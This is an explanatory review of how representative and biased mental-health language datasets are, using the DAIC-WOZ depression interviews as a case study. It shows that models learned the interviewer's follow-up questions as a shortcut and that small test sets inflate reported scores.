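# Representativeness and Bias in Mental-Health Language Datasets

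## What mental-health language datasets are and why so few are shared

A mental-health language dataset is a collection of speech or writing in which each person or text comes with an indication of mental state, such as a diagnosis, a questionnaire score or a clinician's rating. Researchers use these collections, also called corpora (singular: corpus), to build and test software that estimates from someone's words whether they have depression, psychosis, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or another condition. The material includes recorded interviews, therapy dialogues, hospital notes, essays, text messages and posts on Twitter or Reddit. Gong, Dai and colleagues, in *A Survey on Mental Health Datasets and Resources*, catalogued 229 mental-health datasets from 2001 to 2025 and found that the number grew fastest after 2015.

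Clinicians are in short supply almost everywhere, and a program that detected signs of illness in ordinary language could help with screening and with monitoring between appointments. How well it worked would depend on the representativeness of its dataset, meaning how closely the people and language in it match those the program would encounter in a clinic. A model trained on essays by American college students may work on other American students but fail on retired Polish miners. A model whose errors fall more heavily on one group than on another is biased against that group, even if its average score is good.

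### From texts and labels to a model

Suppose a team has transcripts of 200 interviews. Each transcript has a label that a model must learn to predict, such as "depressed" or "not depressed", or a score on a questionnaire. The team first turns each transcript into numbers. In older studies these are mostly counts, such as how often the speaker says "I" or uses a word from a list of sad words. Newer studies pass the transcript through a neural network already trained on a large amount of general text, and use the long list of numbers it outputs.

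A learning procedure then searches for a rule that links the numbers to the labels. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the model multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities for the 200 transcripts are as close as possible to their labels. More recent systems have millions or billions of weights. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (Puspo, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) traces the move from methods like logistic regression to large language models, some of which need little or no extra training for the task. The training procedure contains no concept of what depression is, so it gives weight to whatever separates the two groups of transcripts.

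A model can also memorise its training texts, so its score on them is a poor measure of how well it will do on new ones. Researchers therefore divide a dataset into three parts. They fit the model on the training set, which is usually the largest. They use the development set to compare versions of the model with different word lists, network sizes or cut-offs (0.5 or 0.4, for example). Finally, they run the chosen version once on the test set, because a team that tries fifty versions there and reports the best has selected partly for luck. All recordings of one person should stay in the same part. Otherwise the model can do well by recognising the speaker, a mistake known as subject leakage.

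Even on a clean test set, a good result shows only that the model works on more people like those in the training set, because both groups were recruited, interviewed and labelled in the same way.

### Reading an F1 score

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a poor guide when most people are well. Take 100 people of whom 20 are depressed. A program that calls everybody well is right 80 times out of 100 and finds nobody. Many papers therefore report an F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged people who really are ill. Recall, which clinicians call sensitivity, is the share of ill people whom the model flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

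F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low, so the program that calls everybody well scores 0. A model that flags 25 of the 100 people, and is right about 15 of them, has a precision of 15/25 = 0.60, a recall of 15/20 = 0.75 and an F1 of 0.67.

Some papers instead report macro F1, the average of the F1 for the ill and the F1 for the well. The reasonable model above scores 0.90 on the well, so its macro F1 is 0.78. The useless program scores 0.89 on the well and gets a macro F1 of 0.44, which makes it look better than it is. Readers have to check which of the two figures a paper reports before comparing its results with another paper's.

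The share of ill people in the test set also affects F1. A program that flags everyone earns an F1 of 0.33 when 20 people in 100 are ill and 0.67 when 50 are, which matches the reasonable model in the example. Test sets of patients also tend to be small. With ten ill people in the test set, each one the model catches or misses changes recall by ten percentage points, and two published systems may differ by no more than that. For models that predict severity, researchers report the average distance between predicted and true scores. Gong and colleagues add that when missing a case is the worse error, as with people at risk of suicide, a measure that gives more weight to recall is better than F1.

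### Reading a PHQ score

Many depression datasets take their labels from the Patient Health Questionnaire, a form patients can fill in themselves. The nine-question version, the PHQ-9, asks how often in the past two weeks the patient has had each of the nine symptoms in the American diagnostic manual's definition of depression, including low mood, loss of interest and thoughts of being better off dead. An answer of "not at all" adds nothing to the score and "nearly every day" adds three points, so the highest possible total is 27. In *The PHQ-9*, Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001) set the thresholds for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression at 5, 10, 15 and 20, partly because clinicians would find those numbers easy to remember.

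The PHQ-8 omits the question on suicidal thoughts and is scored from 0 to 24. It suits surveys whose interviewers have no mental-health training. According to *Excess Burden of Depression among HIV-Infected Persons Receiving Medical Care*, the omission changes total scores only slightly, because active thoughts of self-harm are uncommon in the general population.

Researchers usually turn either form into a yes-or-no label with a cut-off of 10. To test this cut-off, Kroenke and colleagues had a mental-health professional who did not know the scores interview 580 patients by telephone. The professional found major depression in 41 patients, 36 of whom had scored 10 or more. Of the other patients, 88% had scored below 10. When few people in a sample are ill, even a modest false-positive rate produces many false positives. In this study, 103 patients scored 10 or more, of whom 36 had major depression,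 34 had some other depressive disorder and 33 had no depressive disorder.

Later work found similar results. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) pooled individual records from many validation studies and found that a cut-off of 10 had 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity (the share of people without major depression whom the form clears). *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* (Köse, Petzold and colleagues, 2025) used those results to correct a US national health survey. In the raw survey, 788 of 8,301 people, or 9.5%, scored 10 or more. After correction, the central estimate for major depression was around 4%, with an uncertainty range from almost 0% to 15%.

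*The PHQ-8 as a measure of current depression in the general population* (2009) reports a more favorable figure from a telephone survey of 198,678 Americans. Half of the 17,040 people who scored 10 or more met the criteria for major depressive disorder. But those criteria were based on the same eight answers, counted differently, and not on a diagnostic interview.

A model trained on PHQ labels learns, at best, to predict how people fill in a form about their symptoms. If the label is based on a cutoff of 10, someone who scores 10 gets the same label as someone who scores 24 and the opposite label from someone who scores 9. Predicting these labels may be good enough for some purposes, but it falls short of diagnosis.

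### Why patients' words are scarce

Getting permission to share recordings of people is harder than making them. Public release needs the explicit consent of every participant, and Mandal, Adhikary and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems*, note that many people are understandably afraid of misuse. Participants agree more readily when the material will stay with the institution that collects it, so datasets are often collected on that promise and nobody outside the institution can use them.

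An ethics board has to approve the collection, which may take several rounds of requests. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the European Union and the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) in the United States also restrict the use and sharing of health information. Even with names deleted, a voice or a face identifies its owner, and a detailed life story may do so too. The risk of identification grows when a dataset combines sound, video and text. Some teams therefore release only measurements, such as the positions of points on the face, and others release nothing. LabWriting, a set of 373 texts by 188 people with and without schizophrenia, is kept private because the participants wrote about their personal lives.

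Mandal and colleagues reviewed 89 clinical datasets and found that most were private to the institutions that collected them. Most of the datasets that anyone may use contain brain scans or recordings of the brain's electrical activity rather than language.

Expert labels are also hard to obtain. The reference standard for diagnosing depression in research is a semi-structured interview, in which a trained diagnostician follows up the answers, applies clinical judgement and rules out other explanations. A fully scripted interview needs no expert, but Köse and colleagues warn that it may be less accurate for that reason. Expert labelling takes time that clinicians would probably otherwise spend with patients, which makes it appealing to use questionnaires, diagnosis codes already in hospital records or, outside the clinic, people's own statements about themselves. The scarcity of expert labels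 therefore affects what the labels in a dataset mean as well as how many datasets exist.

Social media seemed to offer a way round these obstacles, since millions of people write there in public. It provided more data, but access remained a problem. *On the State of Social Media Data for Mental Health Research* (Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze, 2020) examined 102 datasets of online and other electronic text. Harrigian and colleagues could determine the availability of only 48, of which 35 were available, three of them without restriction. They could not confirm that any of the 22 datasets with labels from a clinical source, such as a medical history or a validated questionnaire, was available: seven were closed under the terms of collection, one had disappeared from the public record, and the status of the other 14 was unknown.

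They also describe how protecting participants can make bias harder to detect. Many privacy procedures require a team to discard facts such as age, sex or ethnicity before sharing data. Anyone who later receives the data then cannot tell which groups it represents or compare error rates between them.

Researchers have suggested ways to reduce these barriers. Gong and colleagues mention secure enclaves, where outsiders can analyse records without taking a copy away, and evaluation servers, which run an outsider's model on data that the outsider never sees. Owen (2024), in *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users*, suggests that platforms could invite users to donate their posts to research. Any of these would widen access, but they would do less to change who agrees to take part.

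### What a systematic search found

In a review published in July 2026, Puspo and colleagues gave the fullest count of mental-health text datasets from outside social media. They searched Google Scholar, PubMed and other databases up to June 2025, pairing terms such as "depression", "anxiety", "suicide" and "mental disorder" with terms such as "detection" and "prediction". After removing duplicates and screening abstracts, they had 543 papers, of which 259 did not mention social media in their titles or abstracts. They then excluded papers that reused an existing dataset or had only sound, images or numerical data such as questionnaire scores, which left 40 papers with newly collected text. Tracing references back to their origins added five more, for a total of 45 datasets published between 2004 and 2025.

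The collection is less separate from social media than the title suggests, since seven of the 45 datasets come from online forums, and four of those take their labels at least partly from what users disclosed about themselves. About half, 23 datasets, come from clinics, mostly as interviews and health records.

Of the 45 datasets, 28 (62.2%) are in English and eight (17.8%) are in Chinese. Korean, Polish, Japanese, Thai and Arabic appear once or twice each, and a few datasets mix languages. Puspo and colleagues found no datasets in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or language software. Because they searched in English, they may have missed some datasets described only in other languages, though probably not enough to change the overall pattern.

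Depression in its various forms appears in 33 of the datasets, anxiety in 12, suicidal thoughts or suicide in 11, and schizophrenia or a first episode of psychosis in only five. The last count may be low because neither "schizophrenia" nor "psychosis" was among the search terms. Mandal and colleagues, who did search for schizophrenia, list about twenty datasets on it that include text or transcribed speech. Nearly all of these are private, so hardly anyone outside the teams that recorded them can use them. Several are also tiny, including one with 14 participants and another with 34.

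Information about the participants is often missing. Age and gender are recorded most often, but only in a little over 24 of the 45 datasets. Fewer datasets record education, race or ethnicity, and fewer still record income or relationship status. Some datasets cover a single group, such as students, veterans, seafarers, new mothers or, in one case, politicians. Some teams chose healthy participants who matched the patients' profile, which prevents a model from separating the two groups by age or sex alone. Puspo and colleagues consider such matching rare in social-media work.

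Nine datasets are public, eight require a signed data-use agreement and seven are restricted. The review gives no access terms for the other 21. Missing terms may often mean that a dataset is private. For instance, the review gives no terms for a Polish schizophrenia corpus of 94 people, which Mandal and colleagues list as "private" in their review. The two reviews also differ on an American corpus of 644 people, most of them with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, which is listed as public in one and as requiring an agreement in the other.

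The public datasets also include no English text from clinics, which is what an English-speaking clinical researcher would want most. Only three of the 28 English datasets are public, and they consist of forum posts, political speeches, and suicide notes combined with text from a book. Four of the eight Chinese datasets are public, and two of these contain clinical interviews.

Puspo and colleagues also compared citations per year. Datasets under agreement or restriction receive more than public ones, and those under agreement have the highest median. This does not show that restricting access increases citations, because the datasets also differ in language and subject. Many public datasets are in Chinese, while the English ones under agreement mostly concern depression and come from clinical settings, and researchers who publish in English cite what they can use for English. Citations are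 also only loosely related to reuse. The most cited entry in the review, with 1,543 citations by June 2025, is a 2004 study of essays by 124 college students, and the review lists no terms for obtaining the essays.

### What reuse is good for

With most collections closed, researchers rely heavily on the few that are shared. The best-known of these is DAIC-WOZ, which contains 189 English interviews conducted by a human-operated virtual interviewer. The paper that introduced its parent collection had 759 citations by June 2025, more than any other paper in the review whose data outsiders can obtain under an agreement.

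Reusing a corpus makes results easier to compare. When two teams train their models on the same data and report F1 on the same test set, a difference between their results cannot come from one team having patients who were easier to classify. Reuse also means that people who have described a suicide attempt or a war in a recorded interview do not have to do so again for every new algorithm, and it lets small laboratories without a partner hospital take part in the research. Gong and colleagues credit shared tasks, in which organisers release a dataset and score all entries by the same rules, with supplying data and prompting new methods.

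Studies that reuse the same dataset also share its peculiarities. If fifty papers analyze one corpus and its few speakers are unusual, agreement among the papers would not reveal it. Gong and colleagues describe a "data crisis" in which progress increasingly depends on a small number of reused datasets. This seems truer of clinical interviews than of social media, at least in the past. The most reused dataset that Harrigian and colleagues found, a collection of Twitter posts from 2015, had been used in only seven further publications.

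### Four faults

The simplest way a dataset can mislead is by including few or no people from a group. A model cannot learn how older people describe despair if hardly any of them are in the training set. Gong and colleagues write that the many datasets collected from Reddit and Twitter under-represent groups including older adults, non-Western populations and people who never discuss their health online. A rare group also has little effect on the overall score, so the model can perform poorly for that group without anyone noticing.

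When the link between words and illness differs between groups, a dataset may include everyone and still produce a model that works only for some. In a hypothetical dataset of 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, half of each group is ill. Some marker, perhaps frequent use of the word "I", appears in 30% of the ill and 10% of the well in group A, but in 20% of both in group B. A model flags everyone who shows the marker.

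| | Ill people with the marker | Well people with the marker | Flagged people who are ill | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 135 of 450 (30%) | 45 of 450 (10%) | 75% | 0.43 |
| Group B | 10 of 50 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 50% | 0.29 |
| Everyone | 145 of 500 (29%) | 55 of 500 (11%) | 72.5% | 0.41 |

In group B, the marker carries no information about who is ill. Half of the flagged people there are ill, the same share that random selection would give, and the model flags well people twice as often as in group A. A team that looks only at the bottom row would miss this. In that row, the marker is nearly three times as common among ill people as among well people, so it looks useful even though it misses most cases.

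The team would struggle to find this out. If it sets aside a fifth of the data as a test set, it can expect about 20 people from group B, four of them with the marker, which is too few to conclude much from. If privacy rules have removed the record of who belongs to which group, the team cannot compute the middle row at all.

Recruiting more people from group B helps the team see the problem but does not by itself fix it. With 500 people from each group, the marker appears in 25% of the ill and 15% of the well, so it still looks useful in the pooled data even though it remains worthless in group B. The team would have to test the marker separately in each group, then drop it or let the model treat it differently in each group. Similarly, Harrigian and colleagues report that in two collections of Twitter posts, some familiar verbal signs of depression were not equally informative for all demographic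 groups, and that changing the size and balance of the samples did not fully explain the gaps in performance.

A dataset's labels can also reflect something other than the illness. The PHQ cut-off is a mild example. In many Twitter and Reddit collections, the label depends on a user having announced a diagnosis, so it reflects willingness to disclose as well as the diagnosis itself. Gong and colleagues stress that the resulting errors are not random, because willingness to disclose varies with stigma, access to care, demographic background and platform customs. Random errors would mostly add noise, but if members of a group seldom see a doctor or seldom disclose a diagnosis publicly, many who are ill will be labelled "healthy", and the model will learn to classify people like them as healthy.

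Finally, the way a team collects its data can reveal which group a speaker belongs to. If a nurse interviews patients on a ward and a student interviews healthy volunteers in a university office, the patients' transcripts may contain the nurse's habitual phrases and mentions of hospital food. Even if one person interviews everyone, that person may ask more follow-up questions when somebody seems unwell, which makes the patients' transcripts longer. A model can use such features, called shortcuts, to separate the two groups while learning almost nothing about illness. Splitting the data into training, development and test sets does not prevent this, because the shortcut is present in all three. The shortcut raises the F1 score, which falls only when somebody tests the model on interviews that another team conducted differently.

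## The DAIC-WOZ interviews: models that learned the interviewer's questions

DAIC-WOZ (Distress Analysis Interview Corpus – Wizard of Oz) grew out of a University of Southern California project to build a virtual interviewer that could help clinicians recognise depression, anxiety and PTSD. *SimSensei Kiosk* (DeVault, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team recorded 120 face-to-face interviews and used them to design Ellie, an animated woman on a screen. In the next round, participants talked to Ellie while two operators controlled her from another room, one choosing her words and the other her gestures. "Wizard of Oz" refers to these hidden operators.

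Ellie could say 191 things. Of these, 87 were interview questions, such as one asking what the participant is like after too little sleep, and 26 were prompts to say more. Another 24 were neutral noises like "uh huh", and the rest were mostly expressions of sympathy or surprise. The team wanted every participant to hear the same questions in the same words and voice, so that differences between answers would come from the participants.

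But the operators still chose what Ellie said next. When DeVault and colleagues later tried to automate her, they noticed that the operators had paid close attention to each answer to decide when a prompt would draw out more. Although the wording of Ellie's questions was standard, which ones she asked depended on what the participant had just said.

### Who took part

The participants were veterans of the US armed forces and members of the public from Greater Los Angeles. They filled in the PHQ-8 before the interview, which lasted 7 to 35 minutes. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, counts 87 women and 102 men. Of these 189 participants, 57 scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8.

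The DAIC-WOZ sample leaves out most of the people a depression detector might be used on. The participants were all English-speaking adults from one metropolitan area, and they were not a sample of psychiatric patients. Many had symptoms of PTSD as well as depression, and the two sets of questionnaire scores are so strongly correlated (0.84) that a model could learn the signs of PTSD and still appear to detect depression.

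*Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) lists only three depressed Hispanic participants and nine depressed African American ones in DAIC-WOZ. These figures may be inaccurate, because the paper's racial groups add up to 190 people in a sample of 184, and it counts 42 depressed participants where Lin counts 57. The training and development sets alone contain 42, so the paper's count may leave out the depressed people in the test set. Even if the true figures are somewhat higher, they are too low to estimate how often a model misses depression in Hispanic speakers, who make up a large part of the population of Los Angeles.

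The training set also links depression to gender. In *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features* (2020), Bailey and Plumbley report that 17 of its 44 women were depressed (39%), compared with 14 of its 63 men (22%). A model that can tell women from men could learn to rate women as more depressed regardless of what they say.

### From competition to standard

DAIC-WOZ became widely known through the Audio/Visual Emotion Challenge (AVEC), a series of competitions in which teams work on the same task with the same data. *AVEC 2016* (Valstar, Ringeval and colleagues, 2016) offered the corpus as a common benchmark, free for research. Entrants received sound recordings, transcripts and facial measurements, but no video. They had to classify each interviewee as depressed or not, and the organisers ranked them by macro F1.

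The standard version of the corpus has 107 interviews for training, 35 for development and 47 for testing. The AVEC competitions of 2017 and 2019 included depression tasks with transcripts, according to *Automatic Depression Assessment using Machine Learning* (2025). The 2019 competition used an extended corpus called E-DAIC, with 275 participants.

DAIC-WOZ offered transcripts, audio, a fixed data split and earlier scores to beat, a combination few other clinical corpora had. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies that detected depression from adults' speech or writing, excluding those that relied only on social media. Of the 129 results it included, 73 came from DAIC-WOZ or a related dataset, so more than half of this evidence depends on a few hundred people who talked to Ellie.

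The competition kept the test labels private, so many researchers reported their scores on the development set, which contains 35 people, 12 of them depressed.

### The same models, given one speaker at a time

Several teams had reported high scores after giving their models Ellie's side of the conversation as well as the participant's. They argued that her questions supplied context, which is plausible, since a bare "yes" means little without the question. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, suspected another cause for the improvement and trained the same models twice, once on only the participants' words and once on only Ellie's.

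Ellie's side looks like poor material for the task. It contains nothing the participant said and averages only about 190 words per interview. Across the training set, she uses 232 different words, while the participants use 5,858.

Burdisso and colleagues used two very different models. One was a Longformer, a version of the transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) that can process long documents. The other was a graph model, which treats every word and every interview as a point in a network. It links words that tend to occur together, and links each interview to the words in it, with more weight on words distinctive of that interview. The model then mixes the numbers for each point with those of its neighbours. After two rounds of this, it gives every interview and every word a probability of belonging to the depressed class, so researchers can list the words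 that the model associates with depression.

They also combined the two versions of each model, classifying a participant as depressed only if both versions did. The table gives the results on the development set. Burdisso and colleagues published F1 scores but not the participant counts used to calculate them. However, with 12 depressed participants and 23 others, only one pair of counts fits each pair of scores.

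| Model | Words it read | Macro F1 | Depressed people found (of 12) | False alarms (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | Participant's | 0.72 | 8 | 5 |
| Longformer | Ellie's | 0.84 | 10 | 3 |
| Longformer | Both versions must agree | 0.79 | 7 | 1 |
| Graph model | Participant's | 0.85 | 11 | 4 |
| Graph model | Ellie's | 0.88 | 11 | 3 |
| Graph model | Both versions must agree | 0.90 | 10 | 1 |

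Both models did better with Ellie's words than with the participants'. For the graph model, the gap between 0.85 and 0.88 is a single false alarm, which is no evidence that Ellie's words are better. The Longformer made nine mistakes with the participants' words and five with Ellie's, a larger gap but still only four people. It is more striking that a model can classify 31 of 35 people correctly without reading anything they said.

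The combined graph model's 0.90 was the highest score anyone had reported on this corpus from text alone. Burdisso and colleagues deliberately built it to exploit the bias, to show that a record score need not reflect progress. Combining the two versions does not always help, because requiring both to agree removes false alarms but also loses every depressed person whom either version misses. The combined Longformer found only seven of the 12 depressed people.

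All these scores are probably too high, because Burdisso and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for each model and kept the one with the best macro F1 on the same 35 people.

### How a follow-up question gives away the answer

Burdisso and colleagues examined what the graph models had learned by marking where in each interview the words associated with depression occurred. For the model trained on participants, these words were scattered throughout, but for the model trained on Ellie, they were concentrated in one short stretch of nearly every depressed person's interview, usually in the second half. In most cases this was where Ellie asked about past mental-health problems.

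In one interview in the development set, Ellie asks whether the participant has ever been diagnosed with depression. The participant was diagnosed as a child, so Ellie asks how long ago that was, whether they still go to therapy and why they stopped. The model trained on Ellie's words classified the participant using only these four questions.

Ellie may first ask any participant, depressed or not, whether they have been diagnosed. If they say yes, she often asks "how long ago were you diagnosed", which she has no reason to ask after a "no". The follow-up question therefore reveals that the participant said yes, even if all the participant's words are deleted from the transcript. People with a past diagnosis are also more likely to have symptoms now, so the follow-up question predicts the PHQ-8 label, and a model can use it as a shortcut.

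If this explanation is right, a model should need only the later part of Ellie's script. Burdisso and colleagues cut each interview in half and retrained the Longformer on each part. It scored 0.84 with the second half of Ellie's words, the same as with the whole interview, but only 0.60 with the first half. It scored 0.67 with the first half of the participants' words and 0.73 with the second, a much smaller difference. These figures again come from 35 people, but they are consistent with where the marked words appear.

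The shortcut would also produce predictable errors. The model might wrongly flag someone who had depression ten years ago and is now well, because the interviewer would ask them the follow-up questions. It would tend to miss someone who is severely depressed but has never seen a doctor about it, because those questions would not come up. Screening is most useful for undiagnosed people, who are more common in groups with poor access to care.

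Part of the effect depends on training with labels from this corpus. Lin asked 11 freely available language models that had not been trained on the corpus to rate participants' depression from the interviews. The median AUC was 0.59 when the models read only Ellie's side and 0.75 when they also read the participant's words. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen depressed person higher than a randomly chosen person who is not depressed, so guessing would give 0.5. Ellie's questions therefore contain a weak clue that a model can use without training on this corpus, while training on the labels can teach a model to look for particular follow-ups. Lin's models were fairly small, and larger ones might predict depression better from Ellie's questions.

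### E-DAIC and the Italian interviews

*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on two more corpora to test whether the shortcut was specific to DAIC-WOZ. For DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC, it also repeated the comparison on the official test sets.

E-DAIC adds 86 interviews to the original 189. In the new interviews, Ellie ran without human operators and followed simpler rules, such as using how long the participant had spoken to determine when to ask for more. The new participants were 68 men and 18 women. Because more than two-thirds of E-DAIC's interviews come from the original set, a similar result on E-DAIC is only partly independent evidence.

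ANDROIDS, introduced in 2023, is a better test. Its 118 Italian speakers, 64 of whom have depression, were recorded with an ordinary laptop microphone. According to *The Relationship Between Speech Features Changes When You Get Depressed* (2023), psychiatrists made the diagnoses, and the recordings took place in the consultation rooms of three mental health centres. The depressed and healthy speakers are similar in age, gender and education. Watawana and colleagues used the interviews about everyday life, which are available for 116 of the speakers.

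The models were scored by macro F1. ANDROIDS has no official split, so its speakers were divided into five groups and the models were tested on each group in turn.

| Interviews | Model | Participant's words only | Interviewer's words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | Longformer | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | Graph model | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | Longformer | 0.68 | 0.53 |
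| DAIC-WOZ, test set | Graph model | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| E-DAIC, development set | Longformer | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| E-DAIC, development set | Graph model | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| E-DAIC, test set | Longformer | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| ANDROIDS, average of five tests | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ANDROIDS, average of five tests | Graph model | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The earlier result was reversed on the DAIC-WOZ test set, where the Longformer scored higher with the participants' words (0.68) than with Ellie's (0.53). Its published scores imply that it made 12 mistakes among 47 people with the participants' words and 16 with Ellie's. The 2024 study also found a difference of four people, but in the opposite direction. Even on the development set, the Longformer's advantage from Ellie's words shrank from 0.12 to 0.02 between the two studies.

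Watawana and colleagues suggest that a model sensitive to meaning and context, such as the Longformer, may sometimes be less prone to shortcuts than one that relies on keywords. This does not explain much, because the Longformer trained on Ellie's words could learn only from her questions. A simpler explanation is that the team chose each model's settings by its score on the development set, and some of those scores were high by chance. The graph model's results support this, since its scores fell from 0.85 and 0.88 on the development set to 0.59 and 0.62 on the test set. Ellie's questions clearly contain some information about the label, but the DAIC-WOZ results do not establish that they are more informative than the participants' answers.

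The E-DAIC results are inconclusive. On the test set, the Longformer did better with the interviewer's words than with the participants', but both scores are poor. Its macro F1 from the participants' words was 0.40, lower than the 0.44 for the program that labeled everyone healthy in the earlier example of 100 people.

The ANDROIDS result is by far the strongest, and also the hardest to explain. The Longformer came close to a perfect score using only the interviewer's words. Yet *Depression Markers in Speech* (2026) describes the questions as the same for all speakers and in the same order. If the interviewers had followed that plan exactly, their words would be identical in both groups and useless to a model, so something must have differed. The graph model concentrated on questions about family, the past week and work, which are not symptoms of depression. Interviews with depressed speakers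 were also shorter, averaging 199 seconds compared with 268 for the others, so the interviewers may have prompted the two groups differently or left out some questions.

The transcripts may also give models clues. ANDROIDS has no transcripts and E-DAIC includes only the participant's side, so Watawana and colleagues used software to transcribe both speakers. They treated everything between the participant's marked turns as the interviewer's speech, so long pauses could end up in the interviewer's part. In one E-DAIC excerpt, Ellie appears to thank the participant for watching, a phrase that speech-recognition programs are known to invent when they process silence. If depressed speakers paused more, a model could in principle use such invented phrases to detect them. Watawana and colleagues acknowledge that transcription errors may affect the comparison, but measuring the effect would require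 accurate transcripts of both speakers.

High scores on ANDROIDS seem to be a poor guide to performance on other interviews. In *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, Ishikawa and Duke (2026) took a published system that uses text and audio and scores 0.955 on ANDROIDS, and ran it unchanged on E-DAIC. It scored 0.238, the same as a program that labels all 275 people depressed. The change from Italian to English probably accounts for much of this failure, because the system's text component was trained on Italian.

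### Are follow-up questions legitimate evidence?

The best defence of letting a model use a clinician's questions is that they record an expert's judgement. A psychiatrist who hears a flat answer about work may ask about sleep, then appetite, then suicide. Burdisso and colleagues accept that therapists adapt their questions in this way when they suspect depression. A past episode of depression is also a risk factor for another, so a question about an old diagnosis is relevant to whether someone is depressed now.

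This defence is reasonable if the only aim is to predict PHQ-8 scores in a clinic that uses Ellie's script. Even there, the model would add little to what the patient had already told the interviewer, and the clinic could learn the same thing by putting one question about past diagnoses on a form. Asking the eight PHQ-8 questions would take less time than an interview and would give the score itself.

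The defence fails when researchers present the result as evidence that software can detect depression from how people talk, because a model trained only on Ellie's words is given none of the participants' speech. The model would also stop working with an interviewer who chose questions differently. If a nurse asked every patient about therapy, for example, the model would classify them all as depressed, and if she never asked, it would lose the clue it relies on.

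Ishikawa and Duke take an intermediate position. They agree that a model trained on the interviewer's text may learn to recognise particular questions, but they let a general-purpose language model read the whole conversation, on the grounds that it has not been trained on the corpus's labels. The language model estimates each person's PHQ-8 score and passes a single probability to the rest of their system. Lin's low AUC for Ellie's words alone gives this approach some support. The approach prevents their trained model from memorising Ellie's questions, but it does not show how much of the language model's estimate comes from the questions rather than the answers.

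Including Ellie's words affects decisions about individuals even when it hardly changes an average score. Lin had each language model select the same number of people as most depressed, first from the participants' words alone and then from the full conversations. Adding Ellie's words changed the decision for a median of 17% of participants.

### Using the participant's words only

Both studies support removing the interviewer's text before training. The available evidence suggests that this does little harm to performance. Without Ellie's words, the graph model made one more mistake on the development set, and the Longformer trained on the participants' words had the best of the four DAIC-WOZ scores on the test set. Teams that want to keep the questions for context can at least train a second model on the interviewer's words alone and publish its score. If that model does well, part of the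 main result could come from the script.

Removing the questions does not remove their effect on the answers. If Ellie asks a participant about leaving therapy, the participant will talk about therapy, and a model can learn that word from the answer as easily as from the question. The small difference between the two halves of the participants' interviews suggests that this effect is not the main source of the scores on DAIC-WOZ. But Ishikawa and Duke found that the topic strongly affects the output of text models. They compared passages in which a person discussed symptoms of depression with passages in which the same person did not. The text model's estimated probability of depression was 0.42 higher on average for the passages about symptoms, while an audio model's estimate hardly changed.

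Ishikawa and Duke describe this dependence on symptoms as "not necessarily invalid", since what patients say about their sleep or mood is proper evidence. But it means a model may rate the same person as ill or well depending on whether the interviewer brought up symptoms. To measure this, researchers would have to interview the same people with different scripts, which neither DAIC-WOZ nor ANDROIDS allows.

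Deleting Ellie's lines from a transcript leaves her voice on the recording. Burdisso and colleagues tested only text, so it remains unclear whether models that use sound can also learn her follow-up questions.

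## Published results on DAIC-WOZ: leakage, small samples and a test on other speakers

Teams that train depression models on DAIC-WOZ have published very different scores. *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, a review of software for depression screening, lists an F1 of 0.99 for a system by Mao and colleagues (2023). In *Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening*, Hamza-Cherif and Settouti (2026) report a macro F1 of 0.53 for a model that used participants' words, facial movements and voices. Better engineering is unlikely to explain such a large gap, especially since the lower score is more recent. Teams test their models in different ways, and on a corpus this small the test method can affect the score more than the model does.

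### Twelve depressed people

The development set has only 12 depressed people, so each one a model finds or misses changes its recall by 8.3 percentage points. A program that flags people by tossing a coin has a 7% chance of flagging at least nine of the 12, a recall of 75% or more. If a team tries 20 such programs, there is a 78% chance that at least one will reach that recall. Picking the best of several versions of a real model also inflates the score, though by less, because the versions resemble one another more than coin tosses do.

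Zuo and Mak (2023), in *Avoiding Dominance of Speaker Features in Speech-based Depression Detection*, trained the same voice model 20 times, changing only the seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The macro F1 averaged 0.81 on the development set, with a best run of 0.84, and 0.60 on the test set, with a best run of 0.66. Publishing only the best run would have raised the reported score by 0.03 to 0.06 over the average without improving the model.

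The drop of 20 points between the two sets is much larger. Zuo and Mak used the development set to decide when to stop training, which tends to raise the score on that set, and they suspect that the people in the two sets differ. Either way, a development score is a poor predictor of the test score. An older voice model in their comparison, DepAudioNet, fell from 0.61 on the development set to 0.38 on the test set.

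The official E-DAIC test set, with 56 people, is a poor guide to which model is best. Ishikawa and Duke compared 96 combinations of inputs and learning methods, first by repeatedly splitting the other 219 participants and then on the official test set. The combination that ranked first on the repeated splits came 20th on the test set, and the test-set winner had ranked 41st on the splits. They also redrew the 56 test participants at random 4,000 times, allowing repeats, and the test-set winner stayed first in only 32% of the draws.

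Two teams may be predicting different labels. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti compared the PHQ-8 scores in E-DAIC with the yes-or-no labels supplied with it, and found 20 people who had scored 10 or more but were labelled "not depressed". Fifteen of them are among the original 189 participants, of whom 57 are depressed by score and 42 by label.

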